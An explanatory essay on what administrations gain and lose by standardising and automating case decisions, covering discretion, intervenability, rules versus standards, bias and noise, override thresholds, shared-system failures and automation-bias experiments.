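# Standardisation in automated systems: what is gained in reliability and scale, and what is lost in human judgement and the ability to intervene

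## What is gained and what is given up when decisions are standardised and automated

Tax offices, benefit agencies, traffic-fine bureaus and the bodies that assess older people for care all decide very large numbers of similar cases. To get through them, they standardise, which means fixing in advance which facts count, in what form staff record them and what result follows. A clerk with a printed table of rates can work to a standard without a computer. But once an organisation has fixed the facts, the format and the result, software can apply the rule with nobody present. Sweden automated its general child allowance in 1979, as Enqvist (2023) recounts in *Striking the Balance*, a legal study of Swedish social security.

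Automation displaces discretion, the freedom of the person handling a case to choose among lawful results. People may still be able to act on a case through override or review. An official overrides the system when she replaces its result in a single case with her own decision. In a review, somebody re-examines a decision after the organisation has made it, usually because the person affected asks.

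Intervenability is a broader term for people's ability to correct, override, halt or reverse what a system does in time to make a difference. The word comes from German data-protection engineering, where specialists wanted goals that protect the people whose data a computer holds, alongside the older security goals of confidentiality, integrity and availability. *Protection Goals for Privacy Engineering* (Hansen, Jensen and Rost, 2015) defines it as the ability to intervene in any ongoing or planned data processing that affects privacy. The paper's ways to achieve this include help desks, manual override of automated decisions, a stop button for processes and outside supervisory authorities. It also places intervenability and integrity at opposite ends of an axis, because perfect integrity would allow no changes to the data or the process, while perfect intervenability would allow every kind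 of change, on the individual's terms. Protecting a system against tampering may therefore also prevent people from correcting it.

German regulators adopted the idea. *The Standard Data Protection Model* (2016) of the Conference of the Independent Data Protection Authorities requires organisations to be able to intervene from the time they collect data until they erase them. The term later entered a technical standard, a published specification that inspectors can check products against. ISO/IEC's *Quality model for AI systems* (2023) defines intervenability as the degree to which an operator can step in "in a timely manner to prevent harm or hazard". This definition concerns the operator and requires timely intervention, whereas the German engineers had in mind mainly the person whose data the system holds and set no time limit.

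### One claim at three stages

A hypothetical claim shows what changes as an agency automates. Anna Berg applies for a housing allowance, which the law grants to tenants whose household income is below a limit. Her wage is well below it. Her brother, who earns a good salary, has registered at her address for four months while he is treated at a nearby hospital. He keeps his own flat in another town and pays her nothing. Her eligibility depends on whether he belongs to her household, a term the law does not define.

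Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, traced how Dutch agencies passed through three ways of handling such cases. At the first stage, an official meets the claimant and decides. The political scientist Michael Lipsky, in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), called these officials street-level bureaucrats, meaning public employees who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion over benefits and penalties. He argued that they make policy as well as carry it out, because the routines they invent to cope with uncertainty and work pressure effectively become the policy that citizens experience. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) explain in *Automated Discretion* that officials never have time to look fully into every case, and that the rules leave them room to weigh the same situation differently. The official who interviews Anna Berg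 hears about the hospital and the other flat, leaves out the brother's salary and grants the allowance, but a colleague with forty files to clear before the weekend might have counted the salary.

At the screen level, an official still handles the claim, but through a program. She enters two residents and two incomes, and the program proposes a refusal. Her power to change that result varies. In the early 1980s, Dutch student-grant officers could accept or reject the computer's proposal, but Bovens and Zouridis write that in practice they simply pressed a button to accept. The Student Finance Act of 1986 then set out the assessment in great detail, and form processors with no say in the result replaced them. An official who chooses what to type keeps some discretion, since the allowance goes through if she enters one resident, but most of it has already passed to whoever wrote the program.

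At the system level, no official handles the claim. Software takes the address from the population register and both incomes from the tax authority, adds the incomes together and issues a refusal. If Anna Berg objects, the member of staff who opens her objection is the first person to learn about the hospital. The discretion now lies with the system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts who decided, without knowing about her case, that "household" would mean everyone registered at an address.

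In the Netherlands, computers decided 77 per cent of child-benefit cases in 2014, Zouridis and colleagues report, and about 90 per cent of the 11 million tax returns that citizens submit each year. The three stages are based on two Dutch case histories, student grants and traffic fines. They show a path that agencies can take but give little evidence of how many take it. Bovens and Zouridis limit their argument to "decision-making factories" that process thousands of cases under a legal framework, and leave open whether it applies to teaching, nursing and policing. They expect automation to go furthest where the law has an if-then structure. A statute that requires officials to weigh competing interests is much harder to turn into a program.

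### What the organisation and the public gain

The street-level offices had faults. Dutch grant officials decided that a girl should receive less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. The head of the department once saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education. Officials knew many of the students personally, which helped some of them but not others in the same position. A program with no field for car ownership or sewing skills treats all of them alike.

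That equality depends on limiting both noise and bias. Noise is unwanted variation between decisions on the same facts, such as the difference between Anna Berg's official and the one at the next desk. Bias is an average error in one direction across many decisions. A single rule applied by software removes the noise between officials and their personal prejudices, but any bias in the rule itself remains and now affects every claimant. This is a shared failure, which engineers also face with any shared component, because one fault produces errors in every case or machine that uses it. Theorists can formally state the question of how much noise a fixed rule must remove to be worth its mistakes in unusual cases.

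Speed is the least disputed gain. Zouridis and colleagues credit automation with much faster processing and far less paperwork. Savings are harder to establish. Enqvist thinks they are probably the main attraction for social-security agencies, which handle the same recipients month after month, but she gives no figure. Zouridis and colleagues note that Dutch public bodies abandoned several major system revisions at substantial loss.

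There is also some evidence that automation improves the legal quality of decisions. Bovens and Zouridis cite research by Groothuis and Svensson (2000), who found that this quality rose strongly where an expert system fully supported the decisions. Most errors occurred where the system gave incomplete support and civil servants relied on it too heavily. This resembles automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated result even when other information shows that it is wrong. Bovens and Zouridis infer that, for the rule of law, the screen level may be the worst of the three stages. An agency that keeps an official in front of the screen as a safeguard could make less accurate decisions than either a caseworker or a complete program would.

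Auditors also gain, at least in principle, because a fixed rule gives the same output for the same input and they can test it. But the rule can be hard to find. In the two Dutch agencies that Zouridis and colleagues describe, programmers had added to the software for years, and even IT experts could not separate the decision rules from the rest of the administrative process.

### How judgement leaves the decision

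Automation can remove human judgement without anyone ordering it. In Dutch student grants, this began in the mid-1960s, when the agency started using computers to store information and print officers' decisions. Printing from templates required fixed categories of decision, which allowed the agency to assess more cases by a standard method. That method determined exactly which information was needed, so the agency standardised data collection too. Bovens and Zouridis explain that automating one step of a process requires standardising the steps before it.

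For claimants, standardisation begins with the facts they report. Enqvist distinguishes the factual accuracy of data from what she calls their structural accuracy, meaning that they come in a form software can use. An official reading a letter can usually understand a fact stated in an unusual way, but a rule-based program needs it in the right field. The Swedish Social Insurance Agency therefore favours tick boxes and drop-down menus whose options match the eligibility criteria. It has good reason to want cleaner data, because a government commission estimated in 2019 that faulty or outdated information accounted for about three-quarters of the money the welfare system wrongly paid out.

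A legal expert at the agency told Enqvist that a citizen may apply on a piece of blotting paper unless a rule prescribes a form. But the agency does prescribe forms, and in the electronic ones an applicant usually has to make a further choice before a free-text field opens. The designers want people to click straight through, since anything they write will probably send the case to manual handling. In 2019 the agency's own reviewers found that the electronic form for temporary parental benefit had no free-text field, so a parent whose employment was more complicated than the form allowed for had nowhere to explain it.

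Even written information can be overlooked. Another internal review that year, of partly automated sickness-benefit cases, found that the agency had missed information in free text or attachments in 9 per cent of the cases examined. Some of it contradicted the medical certificate. The share of cases decided wrongly as a result could be lower. Enqvist presents these examples as illustrations of a trend and does not claim to measure the harm to claimants.

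Automation also removes the law's open terms. Applying a term such as "reasonable" or Anna Berg's "household" takes judgement, so designers must replace it with something a program can measure. Defining a household as everyone registered at the address will suit most claims, but it can be wrong in law. Dutch designers built one reading of the travel-expenses rules into the student-finance software, and an administrative court rejected that reading. Sometimes lawmakers instead harmonise legal concepts to fit the algorithms.

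A caseworker who hears something odd can go back and ask about it, but in a decision tree each answer determines what comes next. If the register shows two residents at the first branch, whether one of them has a home elsewhere may never come up. Anna Berg can raise it herself only if a designer foresaw that someone would need to.

When a system takes fewer questions into account, officials also have less power to override its decisions. Until 1990 a Dutch police officer could let a speeding driver go with a warning, and a driver who proved that a road sign had been missing could get the public prosecutor to reduce the fine. Under the system that followed, cameras record the number plate and software issues a fixed penalty. Bovens and Zouridis found that the prosecutor could no longer reduce the penalty when a road sign had been missing, because the law did not permit it and the organisation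 had no means of doing so.

Finally, the experienced staff leave. The student-grant agency kept a few of its old-style officials to handle objections and gave the rest of the work to form processors, whose jobs Bovens and Zouridis liken to a conveyor belt. Staff at the fine-collection agency entered data, checked addresses and dealt with stray payments, none of which required legal assessment. An agency in this position cannot easily return to deciding by hand, even if it has the formal power to do so. If its programmers also cannot isolate the decision rules, it may have no employee who can fully explain how it decides.

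### Where the discretion goes

Somebody did choose to count Anna Berg's brother. The central finding of Zouridis and colleagues is that discretion moves to the people who build the systems rather than disappearing. Developers decide which data to use, which agencies' systems to link and which loopholes in the legislation to tolerate. Data analysts look for patterns in the records and suggest which returns to check, so they help determine whose case reaches a human being. At the Dutch fine-collection agency, a small group of developers worked in a separate building within walking distance of the main operation. They were free to propose new applications, and managers decided whether to adopt them. On paper, ministers and senior managers have the same authority over developers as they had over caseworkers, but Zouridis and colleagues add that nobody had yet studied systematically whether democratic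 control of the developers had kept pace.

Some researchers doubt that discretion moved this far. Jorna and Wagenaar, whose 2007 study Zouridis and colleagues discuss, found that operational staff in system-level agencies still had room to interpret, and concluded that the technology had hidden their discretion rather than moved it. Both accounts can be true, because an official who types "one resident" for Anna Berg is using discretion that no management report will show, and the designer who made the number of residents decisive also used discretion. But the official decides one case and knows it, while the designer decides thousands without seeing any of them. If the designer has misjudged what "household" should cover, nothing in his ordinary work will alert him to the mistake.

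### Four points at which a person can still act

Hansen (2015), in *The Art of Intervenability for Privacy Engineering*, breaks intervention down into who can intervene, where, when and how. The answers differ at four points in a decision system: recording the facts, overriding one result, reviewing a decision afterwards, and stopping or changing the whole system.

Errors are easiest to prevent when the facts are being recorded, before there is any result to dispute. Anna Berg can explain her brother's stay if the form has room for it, and an official who enters the data can ask about him. An agency can remove this opportunity without noticing, because the file does not show that a question was never asked. The Swedish systems have built-in stops that interrupt automatic processing when data are missing or score low for reliability. These stops catch gaps that a designer anticipated, but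 a record that is complete and misleading, such as one showing two residents at one address, may not trigger them.

To override an automated decision, an official needs the authority to depart from the result, a function in the software that lets her do it, and enough time and information to see that she should. The Dutch grant officers of the early 1980s had the authority and the function, but they still pressed the accept button.

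People can sometimes still have an automated decision reviewed after officials lose the power to override it. In Dutch student grants after 1986, a person looked at an application only if the student lodged a formal objection. Such review depends on the claimant knowing that something is wrong and acting on it, and on what the reviewer may change. Dutch drivers could still appeal a fine to the prosecutor after 1990, but an appeal about a missing sign could not lower it. According to Zouridis and colleagues, courts face a similar limit because the detailed rules that make automation possible also leave judges less discretion. Bovens and Zouridis propose hardship clauses, which let an agency depart from a rule when it produces a patently unjust outcome. Even a successful review may not undo the decision. In the Dutch systems that Zouridis and colleagues studied, some decisions took the form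 of a two-digit code that staff could not delete, even after the agency had retracted the decision. They could only attach a note that the code was inaccurate. Agencies in the chain reuse one another's data, often without checking its substance.

Stopping or changing the whole system affects everyone it decides about. The officer who upholds Anna Berg's objection does not change the definition of "household", so the next tenant with a convalescent relative gets the same refusal. Changing the definition requires someone with authority over the program and knowledge of how it works. Managers may be slow to halt the program while that person looks for the fault, because the agencies depend on one another. A Dutch child-benefit decision prompts a second agency's computers to prepare a supplementary benefit, and a disruption in one organisation can delay the work of another.

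Human oversight, meaning any arrangement in which people monitor an automated system and may act on what they see, can therefore exist at one of these points and be missing at the others. In the partly automated Swedish sickness cases, officials still assessed whether claimants could work, but the agency overlooked some of what claimants had written. An agency may have a full department for objections but nobody who can switch the program off, and a machine's operator may have a stop button but no way to change any of its decisions.

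## Theory: when fixed rules beat human judgement, and why their failures are hard to stop

Anna Berg's claim depends on the word "household", which is a legal standard, meaning a test that leaves its application to judgement. An official can work out what it means for each claimant, or the agency can write a rule in advance, such as counting everyone registered at the address. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), an economic analysis of this choice, distinguishes the two by timing, since drafters settle the content of a rule before anyone acts, whereas an adjudicator settles the content of a standard afterwards. Rules therefore usually cost more to create, while standards usually cost more to apply, both for the official and for people trying to work out beforehand how the law will treat them.

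Rules are worth drafting when similar cases are frequent, because the drafting cost is spread over all of them. Suppose, with invented figures, that a precise definition of "household" costs €600,000 more to prepare than leaving the word open, and saves €40 of staff time on each claim. The definition pays for itself after 15,000 claims. An agency with 100,000 claims a year would reach that number in about two months, but a tribunal that hears 50 such disputes a year would take 300 years. Software lowers the break-even point by making each further case very cheap to process, but also raises it by requiring somebody to specify every branch before the first case.

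Kaplow adds that people are more likely to do what the law wants when they can easily find out what it is. If the agency had published its definition, Anna Berg's brother could have looked it up before he registered at her address. A standard that is defined only after he has moved in gives him less guidance.

Lawyers often complain that rules cover cases they should leave out and miss cases they should include. Kaplow responds by separating how detailed a law is from when its content is decided. A definition that excludes relatives who have a home elsewhere and stay for less than six months would still be a rule. A tired official can also apply a standard crudely, by counting heads. Comparing a one-line rule with a conscientious caseworker therefore confuses a difference in detail with a difference in timing. Agencies still have a practical reason to keep automated rules short, because each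 exception requires them to collect and check another fact.

### Bias, noise and misfit

Cheap decisions are no bargain if they are wrong. To compare a rule with people on accuracy, suppose that assessors place older people on a scale of funding levels for care at home, and that each person has a correct level. The error in a case is the level given minus the correct one. Squaring the errors and averaging them gives the mean squared error, which splits into two parts:

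mean squared error = bias² + variance

The bias is the average error, and the variance measures how widely the errors scatter around it. The square root of the variance, the standard deviation, gives the spread in funding levels. The average squared error is exactly the bias squared plus the variance. Each error is the bias b plus a deviation d, so its square is b² + 2bd + d². The deviations average zero, so the middle term does too, which leaves b² plus the average of d², the variance.

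In an invented example, assessors assign people to funding levels. Their judgements are unbiased but have a standard deviation of 1.0 level, so their mean squared error is 1.0. A rule has a bias of 0.5 because it places people half a level too high on average. It also leaves out relevant facts, so people with identical forms get the same level even when they need different ones. The standard deviation of this misfit is 0.6. The rule's mean squared error is 0.5² + 0.6² = 0.61, so it is more accurate than the assessors despite its bias. If the misfit has a standard deviation of 1.0 instead, the rule's error rises to 1.25 and the assessors are more accurate. The two errors are equal when the misfit's standard deviation is about 0.87.

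The formula also shows how each side could improve. If the agency discovers the rule's bias, it can subtract half a level from every result and lower the error from 0.61 to 0.36. Misfit is harder to reduce, because the agency must collect facts it does not yet hold. The assessors can work in pairs and average their judgements, which halves the variance if the judgements are independent. Unbiased pairs would have an error of 0.5, better than the uncorrected rule, but would need twice the labour. Averaging does not reduce a bias that both assessors share.

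All these results depend on squaring the errors. An error of two levels counts four times as much as an error of one, which is reasonable if a severe shortfall in care does disproportionate harm. An agency that cared only about how many people got exactly the right level would need a different calculation.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman used the same formula in *Noise* (2021), written with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, an interview with Nesterak, he called it completely trivial but extremely important, because it treats noise and bias equally. He suspects that noise is often the larger source of error. He argues that people overlook it because they can recognise bias in a single decision, as when an employer rejects a woman for being a woman, but can see noise only in the statistics of many decisions.

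His remedy starts with a noise audit. An organisation gives the same realistic case to employees who do interchangeable work, asks each for a precise figure and measures how far the figures differ. Executives at one insurance company expected a variation of about 10 per cent between underwriters, but the audit found about 55 per cent. The audit is practical because nobody needs to know the right answer, but for the same reason it cannot settle whether to automate. A program would show no variation, however biased or poorly suited to the case it was. The insurer had plenty of noise to remove, but it would also need to know how wrong a rule would be.

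Kahneman recommends replacing human judgement with rules only where the judgement is relatively simple. His example is the Apgar score, a short rule for assessing newborns' health, which he credits with removing almost all noise between physicians. He thinks a simple rule is not enough for underwriters and judges, and recommends that they divide the problem into parts, judge each part separately on the facts, and form an overall impression only at the end. Even this approach meets resistance. US federal sentencing guidelines narrowed the differences between judges from the 1980s until the guidelines became advisory in 2005. By Kahneman's account, noise then returned roughly to its earlier level, and the judges were happier.

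The case that algorithms reduce bias is less clear-cut than the case that they reduce noise. Sunstein (2022) argues in *Governing by Algorithm?* that algorithms can counteract cognitive biases because they rely on statistical predictors instead of mental shortcuts. But he accepts that they can perpetuate discrimination, either through the data they use or through the outcome they predict.

Still, a faulty rule may be better than what an office does now. Coglianese and Lai (2022) argue in *Algorithm v. Algorithm* that public officials should compare digital systems, case by case, with actual human decision-making rather than with perfection. Few organisations can make that comparison from their existing records. Caetano, Davis and colleagues (2022) warn in *De-Risking Automated Decisions*, a corporate governance guide, that an organisation may know little about the quality of its human decisions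 unless it already measures it.

### Justice in the individual case

Kahneman's argument assumes that like cases should get like results. Binns (2020), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, attributes that maxim to Aristotle and notes that he also thought it impossible to make correct general statements about some matters, including human behaviour. German lawyers use the term *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit*, justice in the particular case, for the idea that officials should assess a person on her own circumstances, without relying on rules derived from the people who came before her.

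Computer scientists call a model individually fair if it gives similar results to people who are similar for the purposes of a task. Binns argues that even such a model fails individual justice, because it gives the same result to everyone whose recorded features are the same. Recording more features makes these groups smaller, but the model still treats each person as a member of a group. A human in the process may be able to do better by considering information the algorithm leaves out and weighing mitigating circumstances in ways that no algorithm could.

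The error formula already covers part of this objection. The rule that counts Anna Berg's brother ignores his flat in another town, and the resulting mistake is misfit. Where Kahneman and Binns disagree about such a case, they disagree about whether the misfit outweighs the noise that the rule removes. An agency cannot calculate this from its own database, because the missing facts are not in it. It would need people to investigate a sample of claims in full.

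Part of the objection does not fit the formula. Binns quotes an argument from the US Supreme Court case *Rice v. Cayetano* (2000) that judging a person by generalising from similar people fails to respect her as a unique personality. On that view, she can object even when the rule gets her case right. The formula also assumes that each case has one correct answer, and legal scholars disagree about whether it always does. Where the law leaves discretion, two officials who treat Anna Berg differently might both be acting lawfully. Noise covers only *unwanted* variation, so somebody must decide how much of the difference between officials the law intended. But a claimant who gets the harsher of two lawful results because of which official handled her case still has reason to object.

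People also generalise when they take over from a program. The official who leaves out the brother's salary draws on what she knows about men who keep their own flats, so she cannot achieve pure *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit* either. The gap between judges and programs may also be small in practice. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) reports that simple decision trees with few cues can accurately model judges' bail decisions, and a defendant whose judge follows a few cues gets little individual consideration. However, a model could predict nearly every decision and still miss the few in which the judge noticed something odd, and Binns's argument is mostly about those. He makes no strong claim for human officials either, and refers readers to a sceptical appraisal of what a person in the loop can do.

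One compromise is to apply the rule to most cases and let a person override it in the rest. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* suggests allowing overrides when the data contain errors or when unusual facts make the rule unreliable. Whether this improves decisions depends on how well people choose the exceptions.

### When an override helps

When a person overrides a rule's yes/no decision, they remove an error if the rule was wrong and add one if it was right. If a wrong yes and a wrong no do equal harm, overrides reduce total harm only when more than half of them are correct.

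In an invented example, a rule decides 100,000 cases and gets 5,000 wrong. Staff override 4,000 of the decisions, correcting 1,500 errors but making 2,500 correct decisions wrong, so the number of errors rises to 5,000 − 1,500 + 2,500 = 6,000. If staff had picked cases at random, about 5 per cent of their changes would have been right, compared with the 37.5 per cent they achieved. They were more than seven times as good as chance at finding the rule's mistakes, but still made the results worse because the rule makes so few. The more accurate the rule, the more selective staff must be, and the harder it is for a well-meaning override policy to reduce errors.

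Unequal costs move the threshold. Suppose that every one of the 4,000 changes turns a refusal into a grant, and that wrongly refusing a claimant costs three times as much as wrongly granting a claim. The 1,500 correct changes save 4,500 units of cost and the 2,500 mistaken ones add 2,500. The same overrides that raised the number of errors now bring a net gain of 2,000. In general, if C is the cost of the error that an override may correct and c the cost of the error it may create, the share of correct overrides must exceed

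c ÷ (c + C)

If a wrongful refusal is three times as bad as a wrongful grant, letting staff turn refusals into grants is worthwhile when more than a quarter of those changes are right, but letting them turn grants into refusals is worthwhile only when more than three-quarters are. An agency could therefore sensibly give its officials wide freedom to be generous and little freedom to be strict, provided it is willing to say how much worse a wrongful refusal is. Data about errors cannot supply that ratio, which is a judgement about what hardship and public money are worth. A full calculation would also subtract the cost of staff time.

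The same reasoning applies to the funding levels. In another invented case, the rule again has a bias of 0.5. Its misfit is 0.6 for 80 per cent of people, but 1.8 for the 20 per cent with unusual circumstances. The rule's error averages about 1.19 over everyone, worse than the assessors' 1.0. If the rule decides the ordinary cases and assessors decide the unusual ones, the average falls to 0.69, lower than with either method alone. If the agency instead sends a random 20 per cent of cases to assessors, the average falls only to 1.15. Almost the whole gain therefore comes from knowing which cases are unusual. Someone must first learn the unusual facts, such as those about the hospital, because a program that never collected them cannot sort the cases.

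This suggests that overrides are most likely to be good when an official has learned something the rule leaves out, because she can then correct it where it fits a case badly. If she has only the facts on the screen and weighs them differently, she is putting her own noise back into the decision. The agency has difficulty telling which is happening because it seldom learns the right answer. Refused claimants may appeal, but people who have wrongly received a grant have little reason to, so complaints are a lopsided sample of the errors. Field studies have to get round this problem before they can measure the quality of overrides.

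### One fault in every case

The errors discussed so far come from rules that work as their designers intended. Programs also fail, and for these failures the average can be misleading.

Imagine 200 offices that each decide 500 cases a month. In one arrangement, each office has its own system, which has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given month, independently of the others. In the other, all the offices share a single system with the same 1 per cent chance of failing. A failure spoils every case the system handles. The expected number of affected cases is 1,000 a month in both arrangements (1 per cent of 100,000), but the results are distributed very differently.

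| | 200 separate systems | One shared system |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cases affected in a month | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Standard deviation | about 700 | about 9,950 |
| Chance that no case is affected | about 13% | 99% |
| Chance that more than 5,000 cases are affected | below 0.001% | 1% |

The standard deviation is 500 × √(200 × 0.01 × 0.99) for the separate systems and 100,000 × √(0.01 × 0.99) for the shared system, which is √200, or about 14, times as large. In a typical month, one or two of the separate systems fail, and staff get used to dealing with the failures. A shared system usually runs for years without a fault and then spoils all 100,000 cases at once.

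The difference matters when the organisation can correct only so many cases at a time, even though the long-run average is the same. Suppose its review staff can correct 3,000 a month. Separate systems would leave an average of about three cases a month uncorrected. The shared system would leave an average of 970, because each time it fails, 97,000 people are left waiting.

Programs bought separately may still contain the same component, so their failures may not be independent. A correlation of only 0.1 between the failures of any two offices raises the standard deviation from 700 to about 3,200. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), earlier machine learning research measured the extent to which separate systems reject the same individuals, and supported the hypothesis that shared components, such as the same pre-trained model or training data, make this worse.

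A shared system does have an advantage in repair: one correction mends every office, whereas a flaw in 200 separate programs may need 200 corrections. What matters is how long it takes to get to that correction. For a fault that affects every case,

cases affected = cases per day × (days to detect the fault + days to stop it)

If a hypothetical system decides 400 people's cases a day, a fault that affects every case, goes unnoticed for 60 days and takes another 10 to stop will affect 28,000 people. Halving the time to detect it would spare 12,000 of them, and halving the time to stop it once detected would spare 2,000. A fault that affects only 2 per cent of cases produces eight errors a day, few enough to pass for ordinary mistakes. If nobody recognises the pattern for 600 days, it affects 4,800 people before anyone starts to fix it.

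Automation can lengthen the time before a failure is noticed. Caetano and colleagues point out that front-line staff routinely use common sense to check bad instructions, and that an organisation loses this check when software deals with its customers. Monitoring also becomes harder, because auditors are used to asking people why they made a decision, and a system may keep no record of its reasons. A sudden difference between neighbouring offices is another warning of trouble, but this comparison is lost when a single program decides everything.

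Sharing an algorithm can do harm even when nothing breaks. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove that a group of decision-makers can make worse decisions overall by adopting the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than the alternative for any one of them alone. For example, two employers might choose in turn from the same applicants. If both use the same ranking, the second takes the next name on the list, and the same mistakes can affect both hires. An independent ranking, even a slightly less accurate one, might have picked out a good applicant whom the shared ranking placed too low. The employers may therefore make weaker hires overall because each has a reason to choose the more accurate tool.

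Later work limits this worry. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, conclude that considerations of information favour many algorithms over one if the single algorithm is only about as good as each of the others. If it is clearly better, that argument does not settle the question. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the welfare loss in one model of a hiring market and finds no grave risk there, but leaves other models open. Neither result applies directly to a national benefit agency, where claimants are not competing to be picked by several employers. Anna Berg has only one agency to apply to, whereas a rejected job applicant can at least hope that the next firm uses a different program.

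### How many people it takes to step in

Somebody who detects a fault still has to act on it, and one person can help only so many machines. In another invented example, 2,000 driverless delivery vehicles each need one minute of remote help an hour. That is 2,000 minutes of work, and one person can do 60 minutes of it, so the company needs at least 34 staff. If conditions worsen and each vehicle needs help six times an hour, the work rises to 12,000 minutes and the company needs 200 staff. With only 34 on duty, nearly 10,000 minutes of unanswered requests build up in the first hour, and a vehicle that then joined the end of the queue would wait almost five hours.

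Even in normal conditions, 34 staff are too few. Requests arrive irregularly, and people who are busy 98 per cent of the time have almost no slack when several come at once. If requests arrive at random and calls vary in length, as queueing theory usually assumes, the average wait would be about 80 seconds, longer than the help itself takes. Six more staff would cut the wait to about two seconds, but the company would then be paying 40 people to be idle for a sixth of their time, an expense that automation was supposed to remove.

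Queueing formulas of this kind also assume that vehicles run into trouble independently, which is not true in a shared failure. If a faulty update stops all 2,000 vehicles at once, 34 people need almost an hour to reach the last of them, even if each vehicle takes only a minute. An organisation therefore can't use ordinary days to work out how many people it will need in a shared failure, when it needs them most.

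### Operators who have lost practice

Even when there are enough staff, they may not be able to take over from an automated system. Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which discusses chemical plants and aircraft. Designers who regard the operator as unreliable try to remove her, but they leave her the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Usually these are watching the automatic system and taking control when it fails.

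The first difficulty is monitoring the system. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happened. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log does not help much either, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. And if a company installed a computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person, an operator cannot check in real time that it is deciding correctly, which Bainbridge calls an impossible task. The operator can only judge whether the computer's results look acceptable.

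Taking over from the automatic controls is even harder. Physical skills, particularly fine timing, fade without use. After months of monitoring, an experienced operator may handle the controls like a beginner, make the process swing around its target, and be unable to tell whether she or the plant is at fault. Knowledge also fades, because people retain it by using it and seeing the results. Operators who ran plants by hand would come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone called to an emergency must act without that preparation, and so without an up-to-date picture of the plant, when the job requires more skill than usual. The automatic controls may also have hidden the problem by compensating for it until it was too large to control.

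As remedies, Bainbridge discusses having operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or practise on a simulator, though a simulator cannot reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen. She also wants automatic systems to fail obviously, and operators to rehearse a few responses thoroughly enough to gain time. For failures that develop within seconds, she accepts only a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she says they should not build the process. The most successful systems, which rarely need an operator to intervene, may require the most spending on training.

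Bainbridge's paper is an argument that draws on a few earlier studies, and it gives no failure rates. It also concerns equipment that people must control within seconds or minutes. An official who takes over a benefit claim can usually spend an hour reading the file, so not having followed the case matters less. Her point about lost knowledge applies better to benefit offices. She worried that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, whom later generations could not replace. The Dutch student-grant agency had few old-style officials left and was in much the same position.

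### Tightly coupled systems

Bainbridge considers the operator of a single plant, while *Normal Accidents* (1984), by the sociologist Charles Perrow, examines how the parts of a system are connected. In tightly coupled systems, one step follows another so quickly or rigidly that people have no time to intervene. In systems with complex interactions, parts can affect one another in unexpected ways. Perrow's later essay of the same name, in *The Montreal Review*, describes a normal accident as one in which everybody tries hard to be safe, but two or more failures interact unexpectedly and tight coupling turns them into a cascade.

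He did not think his theory fits every disaster. In the essay he denies that Chernobyl and Fukushima were normal accidents, and so regards them as preventable. This restraint matters because "complex" and "tightly coupled" are loose terms that are easy to apply to any system after it has failed. The theory is better at explaining why a particular safeguard may be useless than at predicting how often accidents will happen.

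Engineers usually try to prevent accidents by adding safeguards, but Perrow argues that each safeguard also makes the system more complex and may create a new kind of accident. The publisher's summary of his book mentions Chernobyl, where the test of a new safety system helped bring about the meltdown. Adding an automatic fraud check to a payment program carries the same kind of risk on a smaller scale. The check may catch errors, but it can also block correct payments when the population register is updated late. This can happen without anyone who runs the register or the program having foreseen it.

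Perrow's theory also makes it hard to say who should have the power to intervene. According to *Book Review*, an account of his book, the people closest to the trouble need to act promptly and independently because nobody can predict the interactions. But the parts are also tightly coupled, so what one operator does changes the tasks of all the others, which calls for central control. The review finds no ready way to resolve this conflict.

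Chains of benefit decisions have a milder version of this problem. In the Dutch child-benefit chain, if a local official reverses the first decision, the supplementary benefit that another agency based on it can remain in place. If only the central office may reverse decisions, the local official has to wait while both payments go wrong. Unlike a reactor, such a chain can often be slowed down. An agency could send its decision to the claimant and wait two weeks before passing it on. Anna Berg would then have time to explain about her brother, and staff could stop a faulty batch before another agency acted on it. But everyone whose decision was right would also wait two weeks for any supplement that depends on it.

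Where no such delay is possible, Perrow advises breaking large systems into smaller, less dependent ones. He thought some existing nuclear power plants could not be divided this way and that their owners should abandon them.

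## Experiments on people who check or override automated results

Offices seldom learn the right answer to a case, so they cannot easily tell whether their staff override the machine when they should. Experimenters can avoid this problem by setting tasks whose answers they know, or by planting evidence that contradicts the machine, and then recording when people accept its suggestion.

### Too much trust, too little, and trust in what one already believes

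*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), a study of people who worked with erroneous algorithmic scores, contrasts automation bias, in which people follow a machine's advice too much, with algorithm aversion, in which they follow it too little even when they have evidence that the system is more accurate than they are. Automation bias can lead to errors of commission or omission. An official makes an error of commission if she accepts the program's refusal of Anna Berg's claim despite having a letter about the brother's own flat in front of her, and an error of omission if she never opens the letter because the program raised no warning.

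Demonstrating automation bias requires showing that people follow bad advice more often when it comes from a machine than when it comes from a person. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc made this comparison in three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance together with other evidence that contradicted it. Some learned that an algorithm had made the prediction, others that a human expert had. In the first experiment, with 605 participants, people followed the algorithm no more than they followed the expert, and a second experiment with 904 participants gave the same result. These results rule out much greater deference to the algorithm than to the expert in that task, but people may still have given both advisers too much weight.

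The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence, meaning that people adopt advice when it matches a stereotype and otherwise rely on their own judgement.

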